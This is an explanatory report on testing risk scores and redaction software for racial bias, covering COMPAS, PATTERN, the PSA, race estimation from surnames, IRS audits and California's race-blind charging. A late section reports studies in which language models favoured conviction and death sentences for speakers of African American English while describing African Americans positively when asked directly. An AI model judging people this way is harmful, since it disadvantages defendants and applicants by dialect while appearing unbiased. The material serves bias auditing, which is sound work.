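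A group's false positive rate can fall when policing gets worse. If officers arrested another 600 low-risk people from group D for trivial offences, 480 of them would not reoffend, and the tool would flag none of the 600. Group D's false positive rate would fall from 33% to 19%, although the tool would still wrongly flag the same 200 people.

This is a strong argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof that a model is biased, but a weaker reason to ignore the gap. If a flag means jail, 200 members of group D who would not have reoffended are jailed, compared with 80 members of group C, and a court may reasonably care about that however accurate the tool is. The argument also assumes that the risks are correct. If they come from arrest records, the 60% may partly measure policing rather than reoffending.

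### PATTERN

The US federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN to help decide how quickly people can earn early release. Eligible prisoners in approved programmes can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part. Those PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk for both general and violent reoffending can earn 15. Purves and Davis (2022) note in *Criminal justice algorithms* that PATTERN does not use race as an input.

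Congress requires an annual check of the tool's racial and ethnic neutrality. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prisons between October 2018 and September 2019. Researchers calculated their scores afterwards, because PATTERN was not yet in use, and checked for a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years. The results for men on the general scale, counting medium and high risk as a flag, were:

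| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 10,869 | 14,750 | 7,514 | 1,421 | 582 |
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 59% | 39% | 65% | 26% |
| PPV | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

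PATTERN's gap in false positive rates between Black and white men is about as large as the gap in the COMPAS data, but base rates explain much less of it. If white men had had Black men's base rate but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would have risen only from 19% to 25%. Flagged Black men also reoffended less often than flagged white men, whereas in the COMPAS data they reoffended slightly more often. The National Institute of Justice quotes Goel and colleagues' view that false positive rates "often tell us more about the underlying populations than about bias", but PATTERN's calibration is separate evidence of a problem.

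The researchers used regression to compare reoffending among people of different groups who had the same score. On the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the scale overstates Black men's risk by more than these figures suggest.

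The violence scale errs in the opposite direction, because Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new violent arrest. An agency therefore has to test each scale separately.

Selection rates alone would not have shown the problem for women. The general scale flagged about a fifth of both Black and white women, although 27% of Black women reoffended, compared with 34% of white women. At the same score, Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women. The gap was 6.9 points in the group released a year earlier.

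AUC was 0.80 for white men (confidence interval 0.79 to 0.81) and 0.75 for Black men (0.75 to 0.76), a difference too large to be chance. But Black men's scores also varied less (standard deviation 20 points, compared with 25 for white men), which makes Black men harder to rank. The lower AUC therefore does not necessarily mean that the inputs are less informative about them.

Results for the smallest groups are based on too few people to be reliable. The general scale flagged 11 of the 96 Asian women in the study, and 10 of those 11 reoffended. This gives a PPV of 91%, but the confidence interval runs from 59% to almost 100%. The violence scale had a false negative rate of 100% for this group because only one woman had a new violent arrest, and the scale had rated her low risk.

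### One pretrial tool in two places

In *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, Hamilton (2021) tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and across Kentucky. The Cook County data cover about 36,000 released defendants, 82% of them Black. The Kentucky data cover about 161,000, 83% of them white. Hamilton used the PSA's scale for new arrests and counted defendants as flagged only if they received one of the top two of its six scores.

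| | Cook County, white | Cook County, Black | Kentucky, white | Kentucky, Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Selection rate | 9.1% | 12.5% | 9.9% | 16.2% |
| PPV | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| False negative rate | 83.7% | 83.8% | 79.8% | 69.5% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

In Kentucky, the two groups had almost the same base rate and PPV, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. This is consistent with the identity because the false negative rates also differed. The PSA flagged a larger share of Black defendants, both among those who later had a new arrest and among those who did not.

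A real difference in risk is not a good explanation. If the scores were accurate, two groups with the same base rate would have the same average predicted risk, but the PSA gave Black defendants higher scores overall. It rated 33% of them low risk, compared with 47% of white defendants. Black defendants had a new arrest slightly less often than white defendants with the same rating, both at low ratings (5.3% compared with 6.2%) and at medium ratings (11.9% compared with 13.0%). If each rating had corresponded to the same arrest rate in both groups, 12.1% of Black defendants would have had a new arrest, instead of 11.1%. The PSA therefore slightly overestimated their risk, which the PPV did not show.

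In Cook County, the PSA underestimated Black defendants' risk of a new arrest. Among people it rated low risk, 14.2% of Black defendants and 8.6% of white ones had a new arrest. More crime or more policing could explain the difference, but no one can tell which from these data. Because the same formula erred in opposite directions in two places, an agency cannot rely on a test done somewhere else. Hamilton suggests the PSA performed better in Kentucky partly because some of its training data came from there.

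The study also shows why an agency should look at the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance. The 0.9-point difference among low-risk defendants in Kentucky is highly significant because the data include so many people. The 2.3-point gap in PPV in Cook County is larger but could easily be chance, because the PSA flagged only about 600 of the white defendants there.

Hamilton compares selection rates using a rule of thumb from US employment law. If one group gets a favourable result less than 80% as often as another, this is initial evidence of disparate impact, which an employer can try to justify. Black defendants got a low-risk rating 62% as often as white defendants in Cook County and 72% as often in Kentucky. Among everyone the PSA scored in Cook County, including people judges did not release, the figure was 58%.

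Detained defendants have little opportunity to be rearrested, so the other comparisons include only people whom judges released. If judges released Black defendants only when they seemed especially safe, the selection effect behind Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal could explain some of the apparent overestimate in Kentucky. The follow-up period also varied by case, so a group whose cases took longer to reach trial had more time to be rearrested.

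## Testing when group membership or true outcomes are unknown

To compare error rates between groups, an agency must know which group each person belongs to and what each person did. Many agencies never ask about race. US lenders cannot require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state it, and the Internal Revenue Service does not collect it from taxpayers. Even when an agency records race, arrest records miss undetected offences and contain little information about people who spent the follow-up period in jail.

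### Estimating group membership from surname and address

Investigators often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and addresses. Return to groups A and B, which are the same size. 80% of A live in North and 80% of B live in South. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 members of B have a certain surname, compared with 1 in 1,000 members of A. For someone with that surname who lives in South, Bayes' rule works like this:

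1. Without any information, the odds that the person belongs to B rather than A are 1 to 1.
2. The surname is three times as common in B, so the odds rise to 3 to 1.
3. Members of B are four times as likely to live in South (80% compared with 20%), so the odds rise to 12 to 1. This is a probability of 12/13, or 92%.

Someone with the same surname in North has odds of 3 × 1/4, or 0.75 to 1, which is a probability of 43%. This multiplication is correct only if surname and address are unrelated within each group. If members of B who live in North often have surnames typical of A, perhaps because of intermarriage, the probabilities will be wrong.

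US regulators used BISG in a car-loan case against Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement. Critics objected that the method exaggerates racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this can happen.

Investigators usually choose a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and count a person as a member of a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it is above that threshold. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Each neighbourhood has 100 applicants. The rich one has 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B, so the lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 points. An investigator who knows only addresses and uses a 50% threshold would count everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B, and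 would measure a gap of 100 points.

The alternative is weighting, which counts each rich applicant as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the correct 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours from different groups alike.

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholds overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold increased the overstatement. A 90% threshold also left 63% of applicants unclassified. The Black applicants it correctly classified as Black lived in mostly Black tracts and had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere.

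When a score ignores race, weighting gives the correct gap in selection rates if the investigator estimates group membership from every input to the score, not just surname and address. This works because two people with the same inputs to the estimate then get the same score. The error rates may still be wrong, because they also depend on what people did. Making the estimate requires a sample that records people's group alongside all the inputs.

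### Putting bounds on a gap

A third approach, linear regression, fits a straight line relating the outcome to the estimated probability of belonging to B. The difference between the line's values at 0% and 100% estimates the gap between the groups. In the earlier example where police recording differs by group, 7.2% of people in North and 10.8% in South have a recorded reoffence, and the probability of belonging to B is 20% in North and 80% in South. The recorded rate rises by 3.6 points as the probability rises by 60 points, which implies a gap of 6 points between the groups.

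The table shows what an investigator who knew only people's neighbourhoods would measure:

| Gap in recorded reoffending | Recording differs by group | Recording differs by neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True gap in the records | 6 points | 3.6 points |
| Threshold of 50% | 3.6 | 6 |
| Weighting | 2.16 | 3.6 |
| Regression | 6 | 10 |

Weighting is correct when only neighbourhood matters, and regression when only group matters. If both matter and push in the same direction, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn, Black and colleagues prove this for selection rates and several kinds of error rate in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*. Two conditions are sufficient. Among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to B, members of B must have the outcome more often than members of A. Within each group,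 people with a higher estimated probability must also have it more often.

An agency can check both conditions in a small sample of people whose group it knows, for example from a survey. The check matters because the true gap can lie well outside the bounds. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. Its overall approval rate is still 10 points higher for A, because a larger share of A lives in the rich neighbourhood. Weighting puts this gap at 18 points, and regression puts it at an impossible 115.

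Without such assumptions, the data may barely narrow down the gap between the groups. In the example where recording differs by group, 180 of the 2,000 people have a recorded reoffence. Neighbourhood totals alone would be consistent with all 180 being in A or all being in B, so the gap could be anything from 18 percentage points in one direction to 18 in the other.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculated bounds of this kind for mortgage approvals, using county and income to estimate race. The bounds contained the true gaps but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. In a study of warfarin, a blood thinner, genetic data was more informative and showed that a dosing algorithm was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients than for others. A court has no comparable data, so asking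 a sample of defendants about their race would usually be more useful than refining estimates from addresses.

### Fairness towards an estimated group

A score can treat estimated groups equally and real groups unequally. Suppose that North and South each have 100 defendants, and that a score flags 50 in each. An agency that treats everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B finds no gap. But the people flagged might be:

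| | Members of A flagged | Members of B flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 35 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| South | 5 of 20 | 45 of 80 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

This could happen if members of B have more recorded arrests than their neighbours from A. The estimate doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on address.

The same problem affects attempts to correct a model. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) warn that adjusting predictions as if people's estimated groups were their true groups generally fails to make the predictions fair. In their illustration, this correction left the original gap between the true groups in place. An agency that corrects a score using estimated groups should therefore test the corrected score on people whose group it knows.

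### Privacy and the law

Asking people directly which group they belong to gives a better test but creates a file that someone could steal or misuse. Some people will also refuse to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applicants who hide their gender because they fear discrimination. If those who refuse have different scores from those who answer, the test will be wrong.

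An agency can reduce the privacy risk by not labelling individuals. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* proposes estimating only how many members of each group are in a set of people, such as those a score flags. These counts are enough to compare selection rates, and they can be estimated well without guessing every person's group correctly.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts the use of data that reveal any of a list of characteristics, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. Sex and income are not on the list, so testing for bias by sex or income needs only the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use data on the listed characteristics where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data,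 such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Anyone planning a test should check which version is in force.

These rules also apply to estimating ethnicity. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that a surname or postcode becomes sensitive data when a developer uses it to infer ethnicity. The inferred ethnicity is also sensitive data, even if it is wrong. A developer who chooses estimation because it seems less intrusive must therefore still show that it is necessary and works well enough to detect bias.

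### How much hidden reoffending would overturn a finding?

Even if an agency knows everyone's race, it cannot count the people who reoffend without being arrested. It can instead use sensitivity analysis to calculate how many there would have to be to change its conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this method to COMPAS.

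They assumed that the records were right about Black defendants but missed some white defendants who reoffended. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the missed reoffenders can represent the additional share that police miss among white defendants compared with Black defendants. They also assumed that nobody was arrested for something they did not do.

In ProPublica's data, 39% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants had a new arrest within two years. For the true rates to be equal, another 12% of white defendants, or 294 people, must have reoffended without an arrest. Nobody knows whether COMPAS flagged those 294, so each measure has a range:

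| | White, as recorded | White, with 294 hidden reoffenders | Black, as recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 39% | 51% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% to 29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% | 28% |
| PPV | 59% | 59% to 94% | 63% |

If COMPAS flagged none of the hidden reoffenders, the false positive rate for white defendants would be 349 of the 1,194 who truly did not reoffend, or 29%. If it flagged all of them, 294 of the 349 apparent false positives would be correct, and the rate would be 5%.

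The gap between Black and white defendants remains in either case. This complicates the argument that unequal error rates result merely from unequal base rates. If the base rates differ only because police miss more white reoffenders, the true gap could be larger than the recorded one. For example, if COMPAS flagged missed reoffenders as often as known ones, the false positive rate for white defendants would fall to about 16%.

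Findings about calibration are more fragile. COMPAS passed a test that compared Black and white defendants with the same score, but it would fail if there were 20 hidden reoffenders, fewer than 1% of the white defendants, all with a score of 8. Because that pattern is unlikely, Fogliato and colleagues also limited the hidden reoffenders at each score to a tenth of the known ones. COMPAS would still fail with 30 hidden reoffenders under that limit.

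Sensitivity analysis can also weaken a finding of bias. The researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that it overestimated white people's risk of re-arrest compared with Black people's. The score could have been calibrated if another 1,001 of the 31,607 white people had reoffended without being arrested, which would require police to have missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders. An agency that lowered white people's scores because of this finding could be responding to an error in the records rather than in the score.

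These figures show how hidden reoffending could affect the results, but an agency needs outside evidence, such as surveys of offending, to estimate how much there is. It should also repeat the analysis with the hidden reoffenders among Black defendants instead, because police in the FBI data made arrests less often for violent crimes when the offender was Black.

### Estimating outcomes for people in jail

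Tests of pretrial scores usually cover only people whom judges released, as Hamilton's study of the PSA did. If judges detain the defendants who seem most dangerous, the released group will look safer than defendants as a whole, and the size of this effect can differ by race.

The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use the fact that some judges release more people than others. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that three judges have these results for defendants of one race:

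| Share of defendants released | Share of released defendants with a new arrest |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 14% |
| 75% | 17% |
| 90% | 20% |

Each 15-point increase in a judge's release rate adds 3 points to the arrest rate. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an arrest rate of 22%, which estimates the risk of all defendants, including those in jail. To estimate a score's error rates, the researcher extends the line in the same way for the share of defendants whom the score flags and who are arrested again. The researcher repeats this for each race to compare error rates in a way that does not depend on whom the judges chose to release.

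Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method in New York City to a machine learning model trained without race. The model would have recommended release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct.

The method is most convincing when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then needs little extension. If the most lenient judge releases only 70%, a straight line and a curve may fit the known points equally well but give very different estimates at 100%. The method is unreliable in a court that has only a few judges or sends serious cases to particular judges. It also estimates only what would have been recorded after release, so any bias in arrests remains in the estimate.

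### When re-arrests happen

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) examines when COMPAS defendants were rearrested, not just whether it happened within two years. It uses the log-rank test to compare Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk category. Suppose that on a given day, 600 Black and 400 white defendants are still free and have not been rearrested. If police arrest 10 of them that day and both groups have equal risk, the expected split is 6 Black defendants and 4 white ones. The test adds up the differences between actual and expected arrests over the whole period. Defendants who return to custody for another reason, such as missing a probation meeting, are counted only until the day they return.

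The test found no significant difference between Black and white defendants in the medium- and high-risk categories. In the low-risk category, a significant difference appeared after about seven months, with Black defendants rearrested sooner. Han and colleagues conclude that factors other than the algorithm affect reoffending, and suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support builds up over time.

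The data are compatible with that explanation but do not establish it. The test assumes that the risk category captures everything relevant about a person's age, record and background. But Black defendants in the low-risk category probably had higher average scores than white defendants in it, which could partly explain why they were re-arrested sooner. Heavier policing could also have led to earlier re-arrests.

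The seven-month point is also weak evidence that the gap began then. Few people have been rearrested in the first months, so a difference that exists from the start may not become statistically significant until later. The test cannot show that the algorithm is unbiased in the other categories. Similar re-arrest patterns at the same risk level are a form of calibration, which a score can achieve by matching biased records.

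### A full case: US tax audits

Random tax audits provide a check on what people did that criminal justice lacks. The IRS audits about 0.54% of tax returns (Schofield, 2023, *Weekend Reads*) and selects them without using race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers more often.

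"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimates taxpayers' race from their names and addresses. Under certain conditions, weighting by these estimates gives a lower bound on the racial disparity in audit rates, and regression on them gives an upper bound. The study checked those conditions by matching some taxpayers to voter registration records that state their race. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lower figure is a large disparity, so the uncertainty about race does not affect the main conclusion.

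Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers that the IRS pays even to those who owe no income tax. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits. Black claimants were therefore about 2.8 times as likely as other claimants to be audited, so claimants' lower incomes cannot fully explain the disparity.

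One possible reason is that Black claimants underpaid more often or by larger amounts. Ordinary audits cannot test this, because they cover only people the IRS already suspected. The IRS also audits a random sample of returns for research. These audits show how much tax people underpaid whether or not the selection system would have chosen them, although auditors can still miss well-hidden income. The researchers used the results to simulate whom the IRS would audit under different rules.

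Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the disparity among EITC claimants to the IRS's policy of prioritizing overclaimed refundable credits over other underpayment. Suppose one claimant wrongly lists a nephew as a dependent and receives $3,000 too much, while another hides business income and underpays by $6,000. A system designed to find overclaimed credits will select the first person, while one designed to find the largest total underpayment will select the second. As with the hospital system that used cost as its label, race was not an input, and the disparity came from what the system was designed to find.

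The IRS had practical reasons for its priority. An average EITC audit takes about five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, while very high-income returns are far more complex. The Center also reports that 32% of EITC payments in 2022 were improper, though many of these resulted from honest mistakes about complicated rules.

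In the simulations, targeting total underpayment while auditing the same number of EITC claimants reduced the share of audited taxpayers who were Black and uncovered more underpaid tax. Each audit cost more because auditors had to examine more business income and fewer claims about dependents.

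## Removing signs of race from written records

An agency can remove race from a table by deleting a column, but signs of race can appear anywhere in a police report, a nurse's note or a defendant's statement. One paragraph may state a person's race, give their name, describe their hair, mention their street and quote them in dialect. Deleting a fixed list of words is unreliable because whether a word should be removed depends on its context. Software has to remove "Will" when it is a name but not when it is a verb, and "black" when it describes a suspect but not when it describes a jacket, which may be evidence.

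### What California requires of prosecutors

Since January 1, 2025, California law has required prosecutors to review most cases twice before charging anyone, first without signs of race and then with them. The aim is to reduce unconscious bias. The software involved controls what the decision-maker can read and gives no score or recommendation.

The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) set the minimum. An office must hide the stated race or ethnicity, the names and the skin colour of suspects, victims and witnesses. It may also hide indirect signs, such as addresses. According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), the law requires offices to redact only the narrative part of a police report. The process works like this:

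1. Software, or a person who plays no part in charging, redacts the narrative.
2. A prosecutor who does not know the hidden facts reads it and records whether the case should be charged, without choosing specific charges.
3. The same prosecutor reads the full report and all other evidence, including photos and video, and makes the actual decision.
4. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor records why.

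Offices may exempt homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and several other categories, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. GovTech reports that there is no penalty for ignoring the law. Some offices missed the deadline because they lacked money. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that San Francisco's district attorney said the office needed about $1.4 million more to begin. In August 2026, the Commission on State Mandates decided that the state must reimburse counties and cities.

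### How software masks a report

In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) describe an early program they built for prosecutors in a large US county. It matched each report against lists of local streets, neighbourhoods and the people involved, and used a language tool to find other names. It then replaced each name with a label. "Lucy Johnson" became "Victim 1" throughout, so a prosecutor could still follow who did what to whom.

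Those lists worked for one county, but California has about 600 police agencies with different forms and habits. The team's newer program, bc2, relies on large language models instead. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that bc2 extracts the text from a document, uses GPT-4.1 to find the narrative, and then uses it again to replace the signs of race with labels. A final check rejects any output that differs too much from the original apart from the labels, in case the model has invented or reworded something. The program also hides more than the state requires, including addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, landmarks, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

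Walia and colleagues measured how often bc2 misses something by running it on 1,067 police narratives from across the country. A second language model looked for what bc2 had missed, and the researchers corrected for that model's mistakes using a sample labelled by people. In 3.3% of narratives, bc2 left at least one item that the state requires offices to hide. In 6.7%, it left something from its own longer list. An earlier version had failed on 30% by that second measure, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. General privacy software did much worse; OpenAI's Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of narratives.

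The error rate on new reports could be higher, because the researchers measured bc2's improvement on the same narratives in which they had found its mistakes. But a narrative counted as a failure if even one word was missed, and some of the missed words were harmless, such as the name of a county. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of reports, but busy readers may not notice or report every leftover name.

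### Whether a reader can still guess

Even if software removes every item on its list, other clues to race remain. Researchers measure them by trying to predict race from the remaining text, the same way an agency would test ordinary inputs for proxies.

In the 2021 study, a member of the research team read about 400 redacted reports and guessed which involved a Black suspect, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70 depending on the task. A model given only the alleged crime reached 0.63, so the reader could infer little more about race from the redacted text than from the charge alone. A model given the same redacted reports reached 0.75, and one given the full reports reached 0.92.

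Walia and colleagues used 1,445 reports that stated the arrested person's race. A language model rated how strongly each kind of clue, such as names, clothing, vehicles or manner of speech, suggested that the person was not white. The researchers combined these ratings in a logistic regression. Then, for each type of redaction, they left out the ratings for the clues it would hide. They compared people only within the same county, because prosecutors always know which county they work in.

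| Information available | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Full report | 0.82 |
| What remains after the state's minimum redaction | 0.70 |
| What remains after bc2's redaction | 0.63 |
| County demographics, alleged offences and basic features of the text | 0.53 |

The minimum redaction that California requires leaves a good deal of information about race. Hiding locations and more physical details removes about 43% of the remaining AUC above the 0.53 baseline, and Walia and colleagues suggest that the state consider requiring both. Their figures assume perfect redaction and include only the clues that the language model noticed, so the true AUC could be higher. An experienced local prosecutor might also recognise clues that a model would miss.

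In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and white patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. They deleted words that state race, such as "Black" and "Caucasian", and in the New York notes they also deleted names of neighbourhoods and hospitals that could reveal it. Models could still tell Black patients from white ones using the remaining text, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

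Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others reflected what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, possibly because nurses missed the same symptoms on darker skin. Among married women, notes on white patients mentioned a husband more often (64% compared with 50%). When the researchers deleted the 25 most revealing words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell only to 0.73.

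Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten of the redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The model did no better than chance on those ten notes either, because the researchers had chosen four that it got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. Its best results came from pooling all the notes on a patient. The survey therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that models can detect race where human experts cannot. It does support a narrower warning, that staff who see no sign of race in a note cannot be sure a model will find none in thousands of them.

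The researchers then tested whether these clues could carry bias into a model's recommendations. They took real notes on 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients, randomly marked half of the patients as needing a treatment, and simulated doctors who gave it less often to Black patients who needed it. A model trained on the redacted notes and those decisions repeated part of the bias. A 10-point gap in the doctors' treatment rates led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10.

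### Whether prosecutors decided differently

The 2021 pilot compared cases with and without a race-blind first review. The table gives the share of each group that prosecutors eventually charged, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Suspects | Race-blind review first | Ordinary review only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52% (44–60%) | 56% (53–59%) |
| Hispanic | 68% (59–76%) | 51% (47–55%) |
| White | 55% (45–64%) | 49% (46–52%) |
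| All | 57% (52–61%) | 52% (50–54%) |

After adjusting for the alleged crime, the suspect's record, the prosecutor and other facts, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. They had expected this because six years of earlier decisions showed little sign that the office treated similar suspects differently by race. But the pilot was too small to rule out an effect. The 17-point difference for Hispanic suspects is large, and even after adjustment the data are compatible with anything from a modest fall to a substantial rise relative to white suspects. The two sets of cases were also not strictly comparable, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review.

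The second review limits what redaction can achieve. In the pilot, prosecutors changed their decisions in 144 of 416 cases after seeing the full file, usually from charging to dismissing. New evidence may explain most of these changes, but by then the prosecutors could also see the suspect's race. Similarly, hiring studies that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite found that anonymous applications can win more interviews for women and minorities, but that the benefit disappears at the interview, when the employer meets them.

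Better evidence should come from a randomised trial that Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered, also under the title *Blind Justice*. They planned to assign 49,000 cases in five places to race-blind or ordinary review and compare the racial gaps in charging. They calculated that the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting an effect if blind review removed nine-tenths of a 2.75-point gap. It could easily miss a smaller effect. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had finished, but gave no results.

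Redaction can also backfire. Walia and colleagues warn that where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume every anonymous suspect belongs to it and treat everyone more harshly. Redaction does not change whom police arrest, either. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods.

### How language models respond to dialect

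Walia and colleagues think redaction software should usually leave quotations in African American English unchanged, because prosecutors need to know what people actually said. A language model given the same file will therefore process the dialect too.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models react to African American English. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They told a model that the speaker was on trial, gave it the tweet as the only evidence, and checked which verdict it assigned a higher probability. In a second experiment, the speaker had committed murder and the choice was between life imprisonment and death. They repeated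 both experiments with tweets in the two dialects that were not translations of each other, and combined the results.

| Outcome that the models preferred | African American English | Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

None of the prompts mentioned race. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, yet both associated the dialect with words such as "aggressive" and "suspicious". An agency that tested those models only by naming a race would have missed the problem. No court would decide a case on one tweet, so the percentages show the direction of the bias but not how often it would change a verdict. The 12 models tested, from GPT-2 to an early GPT-4, are also long out of date.

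Newer models have shown a similar bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. All three generally rated the African American English versions worse. The gap usually grew when a model rated both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An agency that uses a model to rank applications should therefore test it on groups of applications, because rating them one at a time could hide much of the bias.

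Telling the models which dialect they were reading did not reliably reduce the bias, and in side-by-side comparisons it often increased it. This differs from the earlier finding that models spoke well of African Americans when asked directly, but those questions named a race rather than a dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also asked the models to rate tweets, not to reach verdicts on the speakers. A low rating for being "articulate" may partly reflect a preference for standard grammar, so their study does not show whether these models would still convict speakers of African American English more often. All three models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for stronger models available in late 2026.

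One possible cause is a shortage of examples of African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

### Changing one marker at a time

The experiments with translated tweets are paired tests. An agency can run one on any system that reads text:

1. Take a set of real documents and copy each one, changing only a marker such as the name, the address or the dialect.
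2. Run both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same text.
3. Compare the two outputs for each document.

The agency should check the size of each change as well as the average. If new names raise half of the scores by 4 points and lower the other half by 4, the average change is zero even though every score changed.

Testing people requires a different design, because a prosecutor who saw both versions of a case would notice what had changed. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019) gave different prosecutors different versions of an invented case, varying the defendant's race and social class. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the study found no evidence of racial bias in the charging decisions.

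A system can pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group. Suppose that officers call suspects "aggressive" in 30% of reports about group B and 15% of reports about group A, although both groups behave alike, and that the word adds 10 points to a risk score. Changing the names in a report would not change its score, because "aggressive" appears in both copies, but group B's average score would still be 1.5 points higher. Hospital notes may contain this kind of bias. Adam and colleagues found "very difficult" in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of white patients in Boston, though nurses sometimes used the phrase to describe a vein that was hard to find.

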